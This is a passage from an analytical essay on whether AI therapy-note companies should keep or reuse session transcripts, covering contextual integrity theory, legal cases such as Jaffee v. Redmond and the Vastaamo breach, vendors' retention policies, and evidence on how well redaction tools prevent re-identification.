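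The chatbot's users are strangers to the nurse. They might conceivably receive pieces of her session, if the model has memorised any, but the flow of information would depart from therapy's norms even if they received only a way of responding to grief that the model had learned from her therapist.

### Why redaction or consent may not be enough

Redaction changes the information type and makes the subjects harder to recognise, but it does not change who holds the transcript or what they want it for. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue that privacy rules fail when they depend on the type of data alone. They commend HIPAA for also specifying who may receive health information and what each recipient may do with it. However, HIPAA drops all those limits once a company has properly de-identified a record, and the law then depends on information type alone,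 which is the approach they criticise.

Consent changes the transmission principle. The companies have a better case here, because permission is one of medicine's norms. Clinicians have long released confidential records when a patient authorised it, for instance to a new doctor or an insurer. If the nurse gives specific, informed authorisation, she has followed the rules of the setting.

A patient who authorises a release of records usually wants something from the recipient, such as treatment or payment, and can picture what the recipient will do. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that better wording in privacy notices cannot fix the assumption that people understand everything relevant when they agree. She wants the norms of each setting to limit what a company may collect, with whom it may share the information, and under what conditions. Therapists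 already work under limits like these. For example, a therapist may not begin a sexual relationship with a client even if the client agrees, because the profession doubts that anyone can freely agree to that in therapy, and because it would ruin the treatment.

So a company with the nurse's signature still has to pass the second stage of the test, and the result depends on how broadly one describes the setting. Nissenbaum's procedure starts with a familiar setting, such as health care, and then considers narrower ones within it, such as a teaching hospital. A safe and useful chatbot for people on waiting lists serves the purpose of health care. But the aim of therapy is for this client to speak freely and get better, and the chatbot contributes nothing to that and might make her more careful about what she says.

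The narrower description should probably count for more, because the nurse would not have told the story without the promise that comes with it. But this doesn't necessarily rule out every chatbot. A company could try to show that clients who know about the reuse talk as openly as those whose therapists keep no transcripts. If those clients do talk as openly, most of the objection to reuse based on therapy's purposes would disappear. Correcting invented symptoms in notes is much easier to defend, since clients need accurate records under either description.

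### What 300 ChatGPT users thought

If Nissenbaum is right about how people think, they should care who receives their information. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested this on 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details: the recipient, its location, its purpose, the topic of the conversations, whether anyone had asked for the participant's consent or at least informed them, whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether software had removed identifying information. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

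Only the procedural safeguards had a statistically significant effect. With all of them in place and a hospital as the recipient, the researchers' statistical model of the ratings predicts an appropriateness score of about 41. The score fell by about four points if nobody had informed the participant, by two if identifying information was not removed, and by a little over one if the conversations were not anonymised. Replacing the hospital with an insurer, a university researcher or a big technology company changed the score by less than one and a half points, as did changing the purpose, even to personalised advertising. These differences could easily be due to chance.

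These results give only limited support to a company that relies on consent and de-identification. The three safeguards together raised the rating by only about seven and a half points, and the sharing scored below the neutral point of 50 even with all of them. The finding about consent is also less clear than it looks. Participants gave nearly the same rating whether someone had asked for their consent or merely informed them, so they disliked not knowing. The scenarios also stated only that someone had asked for consent, not that the participant had given it.

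For therapy, the main limitation is that no scenario included a therapist. The conversations always began with a company's chatbot, and participants on average already doubted that such chats would stay private, though about a quarter of them used ChatGPT for mental health support. Someone who expects little privacy from one company may not care much which other organisation gets the text. The nurse spoke to a licensed clinician who had promised confidentiality. The experiment did not test whether people object to moving her words from that clinician to a company, which is the change that would matter under Nissenbaum's theory.

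Other evidence suggests that who receives information does matter in health care. Patients in the NYU survey were far more comfortable with their doctor using a documentation tool than with the tool's maker having their data. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of the theory, the law professor Diamantis also quotes a study of public records by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum, who found that people's judgements were "highly sensitive" to contextual details.

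Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may have objected to sharing whoever the recipient was. They may also have been tired, since reading thirty scenarios with seven varying details is tedious. In a pilot, the researchers required at least five seconds on each scenario, but they dropped the rule because the survey took longer and participants liked it less. Still, participants noticed the safeguards, and the estimates are precise enough to make a large average effect of the recipient unlikely for ChatGPT conversations. To find out whether this holds for therapy sessions, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with therapy clients and include the therapist and her supervisor among the recipients.

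### Does the theory protect old habits?

Nissenbaum admits that the first stage of her test is "inherently conservative", since it flags any departure from existing practice. A rule against all new information flows would have stopped the psychologist Carl Rogers when he began recording therapy sessions around 1940, and trainees have learned from recordings ever since.

She replies that the presumption can be overcome. Rogers could have argued that recordings serve a purpose of the setting by making better therapists, and he would have had a good case. The presumption only determines who must make the argument, and it seems fair to ask this of whoever wants to change what happens to a client's words.

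Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as Uncharted Territory*, thinks AI ethics could use more of this conservatism. He argues that developers often build AI without regard to the setting where people will use it, and so ignore its existing norms. Ethicists can make this worse if they treat AI as a new moral problem that needs new rules. He recommends a "moderately conservative" approach that fits AI into established practices. The maker of a documentation tool would then start from the therapist's duty of confidentiality instead of drafting its own AI principles. This is good advice for session transcripts, because therapists already have rules about who may hear a session. It helps less with a chatbot, because therapists' codes weren't written to settle whether a chatbot discloses anything when it uses a habit of speech it learned from thousands of sessions.

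A more serious worry, raised by Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) in *What's Privacy Good for?*, is that a theory based on norms cannot detect violations in practices that have become normal. Their example is posting photographs online, which people did for years before anyone could turn the pictures into fake pornography. Diamantis expects companies to benefit from this in court. A company that loses to a consumer can adjust the practice and try again, but if it wins, the practice gradually becomes part of the background against which judges assess the next case.

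SimplePractice's default shows how this could happen. If most new users leave retention on over the next ten years, clients may come to expect it, and someone who applied the first stage of the test in 2036 might find no departure from the norm. Engelmann and Nissenbaum would answer that an existing norm is legitimate only if it supports the purposes of its setting, so a critic could still condemn retention in 2036. But the burden of proof would have moved from the company, which today has to show that retention does good, to the critic, who would have to prove that it does harm. Anyone who finds the theory persuasive therefore has a reason to apply it early and to compare retention with what therapists did before these tools arrived.

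### Inferences and model parameters

The norms in Nissenbaum's theory cover information with a recognisable meaning, such as a diagnosis or a family story. In her 2019 article, she concedes that some data, such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, has no such meaning. The norms therefore don't cover it at all, even though companies can infer meaningful facts from it. A model's parameters raise a similar difficulty, because training on the nurse's session might slightly alter millions of them, none of which means that her brother overdosed.

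Engelmann and Nissenbaum reply that inference mostly threatens rules based on the type of data, and that regulators can also use the other four parameters. A norm on what the maker of a documentation tool may do with transcripts applies before any training starts, whatever the numbers later contain. People can also judge what the chatbot tells its users, because that is ordinary language. The theory therefore covers what goes into the model and what comes out, which seems a sufficient answer for the nurse, even if nobody can apply it to the numbers in between.

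They also doubt that AI can infer as much as its promoters suggest. They criticise researchers who infer complicated human traits from whatever data is easy to collect, as in a study that tried to detect emotions from a phone's motion sensor. A system that labels someone depressed on such evidence may not have revealed anything true about them, but even a false label can do damage if the wrong people see it.

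The reply works less well for people who were never in the session. Suppose a chatbot learns from thousands of transcripts how clients tend to talk before a relapse, and its maker uses this to flag one of its users. The inference applies patterns from other people's therapy to her own words. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025), a record of a symposium on contextual integrity, describes group interests like hers as an unsolved problem in the field. Such groups often exist only once somebody has analysed the data, so nobody could have consulted them beforehand.

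Gajavalli and colleagues propose defining privacy instead as protection from the harms of data use. They asked 400 students about 14 possible harms, such as manipulation and discrimination, from AI that infers personal traits to predict course dropouts or choose job candidates. Students expected some kinds of data to lead to stereotyping or discrimination even when they did not consider the data especially private. A focus on harm suits the case of the chatbot user whom the company flags better than that of the nurse. If nobody recognises her and nothing bad happens to her, she may have suffered none of the listed harms, even though her therapist's promise has been stretched a long way.

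### Who can state the norm?

Diamantis imagines a neutral judge who sincerely tries to apply the theory. The judge has to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, wealth, democracy and other values without a ranking of their importance. The parties will also disagree about what the setting is. Nissenbaum has compared searching the web to doing research in a library, but Google would more likely call its users customers. In a dispute over the nurse's transcript, the company might describe the setting as health care operations, in which improving software is routine, while she would describe it as a private conversation. Diamantis expects the side with more money and practice in court to win such arguments over time. He cites the sociologist James Rule, who doubts that conscientious analysts would agree even about the same facts.

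This objection is awkward because Nissenbaum (2007) criticised other theories for leaving real conflicts to a "free-for-all of preferences" among interested parties. Diamantis offers no replacement and concedes that every other theory of privacy may be worse.

Therapy has better-established norms than web search, however. It has licensing boards, ethics codes and confidentiality laws, and nobody seriously disputes that a therapist should not repeat the nurse's story at a party. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that people in familiar roles, such as lawyers and teachers, bring established duties with them. But therapy's codes differ on reuse. Under the Australian guidelines, psychologists should prevent training on client data, while under the American code they may publish disguised cases without consent. Clinicians wrote these codes, and clients may expect something different.

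Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine papers that apply contextual integrity to language models and found that they replaced norms with laws, survey answers, the researchers' own judgements or simple instructions such as sharing as little as possible. None of the papers carried out the second stage of the test. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that a law is not a norm, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Survey answers are not norms either, since patients might vote against disease reporting even though it serves the purposes of health care. By the same reasoning, the ratings that Tran and colleagues collected are useful evidence of what people expect, but they do not settle what is appropriate.

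Shvartzshnaider and Duddu add that a model's answer about whether an information flow is appropriate can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the answer choices. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) finds that many attempts to put the theory into software amount to deleting sensitive words. A company might one day use a model to select which of the nurse's stories are too private to keep, and advertise this as contextual integrity. It would still be redaction, and the model could not determine whether the company should have the rest.

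Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would rather have people work out the norms together, including academics, government representatives and industry professionals. For therapy, that group would need to include clients. At the 2025 symposium, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin proposed a minimum standard of human dignity for every setting, which would limit what such a group could decide. Under this standard, no flow of information may push anyone below a basic level of capabilities such as health, emotional life and relationships. A chatbot's benefit to thousands of people would not justify a practice that left some clients unable to confide in a therapist. The standard would give a judge something firmer than a list of values, though somebody would still have to decide when a client had fallen below the minimum.

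## The view that session transcripts should not be kept

Some therapists and advocates want companies to delete each session transcript as soon as the therapist signs the note. If the nurse's transcript were deleted then, nobody would have to decide which later uses of it were acceptable. Their argument starts from the claim that therapy depends on patients trusting that what they say will stay confidential. The US Supreme Court accepted this claim in Jaffee v. Redmond, a 1996 case about a police officer's counselling.

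### A police officer's fifty sessions

In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, answered a call about a fight and shot and killed Ricky Allen. She testified that he was about to stab someone, while his relatives testified that he was unarmed. Afterwards she had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a clinical social worker. Allen's family sued, and their lawyers asked for Beyer's notes. Redmond and Beyer refused to disclose what was in them, even after the judge ordered it. The judge told the jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and they awarded the family $545,000.

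The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) that federal courts may not force a patient or her licensed therapist to reveal what they said in treatment. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that a doctor can often treat a physical illness using an examination and test results, but a therapist needs the patient to talk frankly about her memories and fears. The "mere possibility of disclosure" may prevent the trust this requires. Stevens also thought the courts would lose little evidence, because patients who feared disclosure wouldn't say anything damaging in the first place.

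A lower court had wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. The Supreme Court rejected this because a patient has to know, before she speaks, whether her words will be protected. Opponents of retention can make a similar argument about privacy policies, since a company may rewrite its policy after a patient has confided in her therapist.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, questioned how many patients hold back because they fear a lawsuit. He noted that therapy had thrived before the privilege existed and complained that the majority offered no evidence that such fears were common. The majority relied mainly on a footnote referring to studies cited in professional associations' briefs.

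*Jaffee* limits what courts may compel people to disclose, but not how long anyone may keep a record. The Court protected Beyer's notes without asking her to destroy them, so a defender of retention could argue that the law should protect transcripts in the same way. But a patient can waive that protection, and the Court expected exceptions, such as when only the therapist's disclosure could avert a serious threat of harm.

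### What a transcript adds to a note

Linda Michaels, a psychologist and co-founder of the Psychotherapy Action Network, called Talkspace's use of its records "awful" in an interview with Proof News. She said a therapist in a traditional session might write only a few sentences about a patient's progress, whereas Talkspace has the whole exchange. In 2019 Talkspace sued Michaels, her co-authors and the network for libel over letters criticising its practices, and a court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds.

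The network has also criticised SimplePractice. In its brief on the company's retention policy, which ClearHealthCosts quotes at length, it warns that corporations will probably see what clients disclose as "a monetizable asset". In the quoted passages, the network asks clinicians to consider at what point the risks to patients would outweigh the benefit of easier paperwork, but it doesn't demand that transcripts be deleted. Michaels (2026), in *PsiAN Update*, reports that the network asked HHS for uniform national privacy standards, and doesn't mention deleting transcripts either.

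*Do Not Retain Therapy Session Transcripts*, by the company Quill Therapy Solutions, explicitly urges therapists, clients and software makers not to store transcripts, "de-identified or otherwise". Quill sells a competing tool for $20 a month that drafts notes from the therapist's own spoken or typed summary and never records the session. Quill therefore profits when therapists worry about recording, but readers can judge most of its argument without trusting the company.

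Quill points out that therapists write progress notes knowing that a court or the client may read them, so they leave out details that could do harm. Nobody edits a transcript this way, so the nurse's transcript would still include her supervisor's affair. Other clients talk about their immigration status, their doubts about a marriage, or crimes they committed years ago.

Quill then argues that no safeguard makes this text safe to store. Redaction can leave a combination of details that identifies someone, a risk that researchers have tested on other kinds of records. If thieves copied transcripts that weren't linked to clients, the company wouldn't know whom to warn. It might not have to warn anyone, since HIPAA requires notifying patients of a breach only if it involves protected health information. The company could also go bankrupt or change its terms.

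Talkspace's public statements show how much a company's position can change. In 2022, after three US senators asked whether technology companies could use its patients' data, its chief legal officer replied that data about treatment "is strictly used for therapeutic purposes". Four years later, its chief executive told investors that the data had helped train a chatbot. Few clients would have expected this from the 2022 reply, though Talkspace may regard the chatbot as a therapeutic purpose.

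Still, the lack of a perfect safeguard can't by itself justify deleting transcripts, because thieves can steal progress notes too. The better argument is that transcripts are less useful than notes. The nurse's next clinician may need the note, but her care rarely depends on anyone keeping the transcript after her therapist has signed the note. Quill's case depends on its claim that the risk is "unnecessary".

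### Jennifer Kamrass's messages

In 2021 AdventHealth, a hospital company, dismissed Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner in Kansas, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She began using Talkspace, which AdventHealth provided as a benefit, and messaged her therapist about her marriage, her finances and her self-esteem. In the following months she filed a pregnancy discrimination claim, and the therapist agreed to testify for her. AdventHealth's lawyers then obtained a court order for her Talkspace records, including the messages. According to Proof News, the therapist was shocked to learn how much the lawyers had.

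In *What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, Annie Gilbertson, who reported the story, told Hepburn that Talkspace denies releasing the transcripts. Talkspace's lawyer said that the company may lawfully keep them private even under subpoena, and that only the patient could have accessed them at the time. If so, the messages probably came from Kamrass's own account. A court can order someone to hand over records she can download, much as it can order her to produce her bank statements.

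The case supports Quill's comparison between transcripts and notes. If Kamrass had seen a therapist in an office, AdventHealth could have sought the notes and questioned the therapist, but it could not have obtained everything Kamrass said in her own words. The case also shows that the privilege from *Jaffee* doesn't always keep what a patient says in therapy out of court. Judges often find that a patient has waived the privilege when she relies on her therapist's testimony. Proof News does not report the reason for this order.

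It is weaker evidence about training data. Kamrass's messages were an identified record that Talkspace stored as part of her therapy, and AdventHealth could have obtained them if the company had never thought of building a chatbot. A de-identified copy would have been much less useful to its lawyers. SimplePractice says that a subpoena could not produce a particular client's retained transcript, because the company can't tell whose it is. (A determined lawyer might ask whether its engineers could search the pool for a bakery fire.)

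There is also no evidence that the messages caused Kamrass to lose her case. The judge found too little support for her claim, and AdventHealth had argued that it dismissed her because it was closing a facility for financial reasons.

### The Vastaamo extortion

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy clinics across Finland. An intruder copied its database, which held the records of about 33,000 people, from a badly secured server. In autumn 2020 an extortionist demanded 40 bitcoins from the company, then worth about €450,000. Vastaamo didn't pay. The extortionist published some patients' records and then emailed patients directly, demanding €200 in bitcoin within a day or €500 after that. Vastaamo went bankrupt in 2021, and a Finnish district court convicted a man of the crimes in 2024.

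*Cybersecurity*, a paper on digital mental health, warns that an attack can worsen the anxiety or trauma for which someone sought help, and that a leak can endanger patients who have named an abuser in therapy. A leak can also expose relatives, for instance those listed in a file as emergency contacts.

The Vastaamo breach shows that criminals will blackmail patients with what they told a therapist. But the stolen records were therapists' notes, so a rule that companies must delete transcripts would not have stopped the crime. Finnish law requires clinics to keep patient records, so Vastaamo couldn't simply have erased the notes. Still, full transcripts would have given the extortionist more to publish.

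The records also included names and contact details, which the extortionist needed to write to patients. A thief who stole SimplePractice's pool would have to work out who the nurse was before he could email her. He could still threaten the company with publication, and her brother might recognise the story if he read it.

The breach alarmed clinicians in other countries. *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?*, a Swiss interview study, cites it as the kind of event that makes patients and professionals nervous about any thorough electronic record. If therapists respond by writing less in their notes, patients may be safer from blackmail, but their next clinician will know less about them.

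### Do clients hold back?

The case for deletion also assumes that clients say less when someone keeps a record. Researchers have studied this mainly by asking about recording, and Briggie, Hilsenroth and colleagues (2016) note in *Patient Comfort With Audio or Video Recording of Their Psychotherapy Sessions* that there is little of this research.

Most of the evidence suggests that recording makes little difference. In *Recording therapy sessions*, Brown, Moller and Ramsey-Wade (2013) surveyed 25 therapists who had recorded sessions and five clients whose therapists had recorded them. All five clients said they soon forgot the device. A 2009 study with a similar title, *Recording therapy sessions*, found that patients and therapists considered audio recording highly acceptable, both for supervision and for patients to listen to between sessions. For *Videotape recording of dynamic psychotherapy*,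 researchers had half the trainees at a large clinic videotape one session each. The taping had little effect on patients but made the trainees anxious.

One small trial came closer to product development because its researchers recorded participants to improve the software. *Comparing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Virtual Human* tested a stress programme for distressed women, delivered by a human therapist online, a computer-generated character or an electronic manual. Twenty-six participants said they didn't mind the recording, three forgot about it, and four felt slightly more self-conscious. Participants generally accepted being recorded provided the researchers protected their privacy.

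In general medicine, *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* cites a study in which more than 95% of filmed patients said the camera had not made them withhold anything. Clinicians in *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients* mostly noticed no change in how they and their patients talked, though some thought patients might avoid sensitive subjects.

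These findings are less reassuring than they look. People who refuse recording are usually missing from such studies, and a client who kept quiet about an affair might not admit it on a questionnaire either. Five clients is also a very small sample. The recordings went mostly to supervisors and researchers, and Brown and colleagues noted that clients may not always have understood how the recordings were used. A client who forgets about a tape recorder might react differently if she learned that a software company would keep her words indefinitely.

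The evidence that clients hold back has similar faults. About a third of patients in the NYU survey expected to censor themselves more about mental health, but they were predicting their own behaviour. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection*, a study of public comments on England's care.data programme, quotes people who expected patients to stop confiding in their doctors if outside agencies could see the records. The commenters were often angry about the programme, and nobody measured whether patients said less.

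A randomised experiment with teenagers offers better evidence on confidentiality itself. In a study published in *JAMA* in 1997, the physician Carol Ford and her colleagues played 562 California high school students a recording of a doctor's appointment. Some heard the doctor promise confidentiality, while others heard no mention of it. About 47% of the students who heard the promise said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who didn't. They were also more willing to see the doctor again (67% compared with 53%). The students were imagining a visit, and the doctor wasn't a therapist, but the result suggests that promises of confidentiality affect what some people will say.

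So Stevens was probably right that patients disclose more when they expect confidentiality, though perhaps this is true of fewer patients than his opinion implies. It is much less clear that keeping a de-identified transcript makes them disclose less. None of these studies compared clients who knew a company would keep their transcripts with clients who knew it would delete them.

### Supervision, text therapy and quality checks

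Therapists have recorded sessions for decades without destroying their clients' trust. The psychologist Jessica Jackson told WHYY that she recorded sessions in graduate school so her supervisor could give her feedback. Recordings can help clients directly, too. *Treating social anxiety disorder remotely with cognitive therapy* recommends that patients record sessions on their own phones and listen to them afterwards.

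Quill Therapy Solutions' *Therapy Session Privacy* replies that recording used to be reserved for special circumstances such as training, and that cassettes did not send sessions to a server for AI to process. Jackson's clients had also agreed to very specific conditions. The history of supervision shows that recording does not always ruin therapy. It gives less support to a company that keeps thousands of sessions, since a supervisor listens to help the client and the trainee, and a patient can delete a recording on her own phone.

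Deleting every transcript is harder to defend when the transcripts are used for research. The published version of Chen and colleagues' study, *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, analysed 1,573 archived sessions turn by turn. Clients disclosed slightly more just after the therapist had expressed empathy or asked an exploratory question, while rapport in the previous session made no measurable difference. The effects were small, but nobody could have found them in progress notes. Such research could continue with an archive of sessions from clients who volunteered, but Quill's rule, read literally, would forbid even that.

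Text therapy necessarily creates a record. A client may write at midnight and get an answer the next afternoon, so her therapist needs the earlier messages, and she may want to reread the advice. Deleting everything after each progress note would interrupt the treatment. A platform could instead delete messages when therapy ends, or let clients erase old ones, as far as the laws on medical records allow. According to Proof News, Talkspace's US users can ask it to delete their data. A narrower rule against making extra copies for product development would be easier to follow, but it would not have protected Kamrass, whose employer obtained the original messages.

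The companies' main objection is that deletion prevents quality checks. Suppose the nurse discovers eight months later that her progress note mentions suicidal thoughts she never had, an error like those in Alma's AI notes. Without the transcript, she may have no way to prove that the software invented them. This is a serious drawback, but SimplePractice's kind of retention shares it, because the company cannot find her transcript in the pool. To help her, it would have to keep an identified copy, the kind of record a court could order someone to produce.

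Retention does more to improve the product as a whole, since engineers can look for patterns of error across many sessions. They could do part of this work without a permanent archive. Software could compare each draft with its transcript before the deletion date and save only a count of the errors, and staff could test new prompts on sessions with actors or volunteers. These tests would probably catch fewer mistakes, because actors might not reproduce the unusual cases in which software does worst. Retention may make the notes better, but the tool does not depend on it. SimplePractice tells clinicians that Note Taker works the same for those who opt out, and it offered the tool before it kept any transcripts.

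### How soon companies delete

Sessions Health, which makes practice management software, promises to destroy each recording once it has a transcript, and the transcript once the therapist signs the note. When it published this promise, it still listed recording as a future feature, and therapists had to type a summary for the AI. Upheal's *What happens to your clients words?* says that therapists can use its documentation tool without storing any session data. ProblemShared, an online platform, forbids recordings because it can't control what happens to them.

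| Company | Recording | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| ProblemShared | Not allowed | None |
| Quill | None | None; the therapist supplies a summary |
| Sessions Health | Destroyed after transcription | Destroyed when the therapist signs the note, or within 7 days |
| SimplePractice, retention off | Deleted after transcription | Deleted when the therapist signs the note, or after 7 days |
| SimplePractice, retention on | Deleted after transcription | De-identified copy kept, with no stated end date |
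| Upheal | Therapist can choose to store nothing | Therapist can choose to store nothing |
| Grow Therapy | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Blueprint | Covered by separate terms | From immediate deletion to indefinite storage, depending on settings |

Retention periods among mental health apps range from 15 days to 10 years, according to New America's *How AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Are Handling Personal Information*. A short period is effective only if the company deletes every copy, and Quill warns that copies can survive in backups and engineers' test sets, where a therapist can't see them.

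Therapists' associations have asked lawmakers for weaker rules than mandatory deletion. In 2026 three California groups, representing psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers, sponsored a bill that would have required a client's consent before anyone used AI to record or transcribe therapy sessions. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), which describes the July version, lists no duty to delete the transcripts. The bill would have stopped companies from storing therapy data or training on it only where this was "inconsistent with applicable law", which would have added little to existing rules. It passed the state Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

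California has a precedent for a stricter rule. Outsiders who ask a provider for information about someone's outpatient psychotherapy must generally agree to keep it for a limited time and then destroy it. Lawmakers could place a similar duty on the makers of documentation tools. This would help clients even when a therapist ignored their wishes. One person complained to the Board that their therapist had used AI even though they had refused AI notes.

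## Can a therapy transcript be made anonymous?

Clients would have much less reason to want their transcripts deleted if software could make the transcripts anonymous. Lawful de-identification doesn't guarantee anonymity. Whether someone can trace a transcript to its client depends on who reads it, what else they know and how good their tools are.

### What redaction leaves behind

Suppose the nurse tells her therapist this:

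> My brother Danny overdosed on March 3rd, nine days after the fire at Novak's, my parents' bakery on Mill Street. I'd just come off a night shift at St. Anne's, and I saw Greg, my supervisor, in the parking lot with a woman from the pharmacy. His wife has no idea.

A tool that follows Safe Harbor and makes no mistakes might store the passage like this:

> My brother NAME overdosed on DATE, nine days after the fire at BUSINESS, my parents' bakery on STREET. I'd just come off a night shift at HOSPITAL, and I saw NAME, my supervisor, in the parking lot with a woman from the pharmacy. His wife has no idea.

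A stranger who had only this text couldn't name anyone in it, but one of the nurse's colleagues could identify the nurse in a few seconds. Every remaining detail is a quasi-identifier, which narrows down who a person could be without naming them. If 40 nurses work nights at the hospital, perhaps three have a brother who has overdosed, and only one has parents whose bakery burned. A colleague who recognizes the nurse from these details also learns about the affair.

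A reader could also recover a date that the tool removed. A tool that follows the list would probably leave in "nine days" because it is an interval rather than a calendar date. Anyone who finds the fire in a local newspaper can then count forward nine days to the date of the overdose.

*Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) used transcripts of 77 real one-hour therapy sessions with six clients. The researchers replaced identifying details with labels such as HUSBAND and HOMETOWN. These labels keep the conversation readable, but they also preserve who did what to whom, and an acquaintance could recognise the client from that.

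*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) went further with records from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. The hospital had already removed names, addresses and identity numbers. The researchers then reviewed every record by hand and removed or generalised quasi-identifiers and highly distinctive content. This is closer to what the nurse would need, but somebody has to read each record. A company with a large pool of transcripts couldn't afford that, and the nurse might not want a stranger reading about her brother, even to protect her privacy.

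### The arithmetic of missed identifiers

Real tools also miss some names and dates. If a tool detects each identifier with probability *p*, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of *n* identifiers is 1 − *pⁿ*. With a detection rate of 99% and 20 identifiers in a session, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A client who mentions 20 identifiers in each of 40 sessions mentions 800 in a year, and even a tool with a 99.9% detection rate has about a 55% chance of missing at least one of them.

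Recent tests suggest that 99.9% is optimistic. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested a free tool that combines fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model. At its most thorough setting, the tool found 98.9% of identifiers in nursing notes (missing 10 of 889) and 95.3% in hospital discharge summaries. The table shows the formula's results at these rates.

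| Detection rate | Chance of a miss among 20 identifiers | Chance of a miss among 800 identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 95.3% (discharge summaries) | 62% | Almost 100% |
| 98.9% (nursing notes) | 20% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 55% |

The assumption of independence is wrong in practice because misses cluster. A tool that doesn't recognise a nickname will probably miss it every time. Clustering makes a given session more likely to have no misses, but a session with one miss will tend to have several.

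Some misses also matter much more than others. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, had annotators mark 5,322 identifiers in 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, and nearly three-quarters were dates. A missed date in the nurse's transcript would reveal little, but her surname would identify her. The 55% is therefore the chance that a year of her transcripts still contains something the company thinks it has removed, not the chance that somebody identifies her.

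The best language models in that test found about 96–98% of the marked identifiers. They did worst on local ones, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital and the names of its buildings. When the researchers listed these categories in the instructions, one model found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had previously missed. A hospital can write such a list, but a company that serves therapists across the country can't know the local names in every town. If everyone in the nurse's town calls St. Anne's "the Hill", a general tool may well leave that nickname in.

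The human annotators missed identifiers too. The models removed 414 items that nobody had marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them found that all were real identifiers. Published detection rates therefore depend on how accurately people marked the identifiers.

De-identification tools may also work less well on new kinds of text. Burkin cites a model trained on one set of hospital records that found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes. Simple dictionary tools found 97% of the names in those notes. A conversation about grief differs more from either hospital's records than those records differ from each other. Therapy companies would have to test their tools on therapy sessions to know how well they work.

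A company can catch more identifiers by removing more text, but much of what it removes will be harmless. Burkin's tool found 98.9% of identifiers at one setting, but only a little over half of the items it flagged were identifiers. At a more selective setting, it found 96.5%, and 83% of the items it flagged were identifiers.

### Which tools protect people best

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attacker could still work out who someone was from redacted text. Simply counting missed identifiers would treat a missed state and a missed surname as equal errors. The test used 100 profiles based on US census data, with invented names and contact details added. A language model wrote conversations around these profiles, including medical appointments, the closest setting to therapy in the test. Twelve tools then redacted the text, and another language model tried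 to recover the details.

The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five Americans would be expected to match them all. The details were stated plainly in some conversations, but written in an unusual form or only implied in others.

| Tool | Plainly stated | Unusual form | Only implied |
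|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial tool) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| Presidio (Microsoft's open-source tool) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure protected people best, but partly by deleting a lot of harmless text. The language model was more precise. These percentages can be used to compare the tools but not to estimate the risk to an ordinary client, because the researchers chose people whose details made them nearly unique.

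The middle column is probably the most relevant to therapy, because people rarely speak in the formats that redaction software expects. They spell out an email address aloud, give half a phone number and then correct themselves, or say "the Tuesday after Easter", and transcription software adds its own errors. In the last column, where the text only implied who someone was, redaction hardly helped, although attackers succeeded less often with such text even before redaction.

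Every tested tool did worse when the text contained more personal details. When it contained nine quasi-identifiers and no direct identifiers, the attacker still re-identified about 60% of people after Presidio had processed it. A therapy client may reveal nine such details in her first session.

Therapy researchers use Presidio. For *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), researchers transcribed recordings of real sessions on their own computers, ran the text through Presidio and kept only the processed text. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested Presidio on 204 referral letters. It found 76% of the identifying words, but only 17% of the words it removed were identifying. Llama 3.3, a language model, found 99% of the identifying words, and 75% of the words it removed were identifying. A company that chose Presidio for its convenience would get considerably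 less protection.

Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which one language model attacks the text and another rewrites it, in repeated rounds. An attacker re-identified 2% of people from plainly stated details when the researchers had specified exactly which attributes to hide, and 56% when they had used Presidio's standard list. The method works well when somebody knows in advance what could identify a person, but standard lists omit details specific to one person's life, such as a fire at the family bakery.

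### From a governor's records to hospital notes

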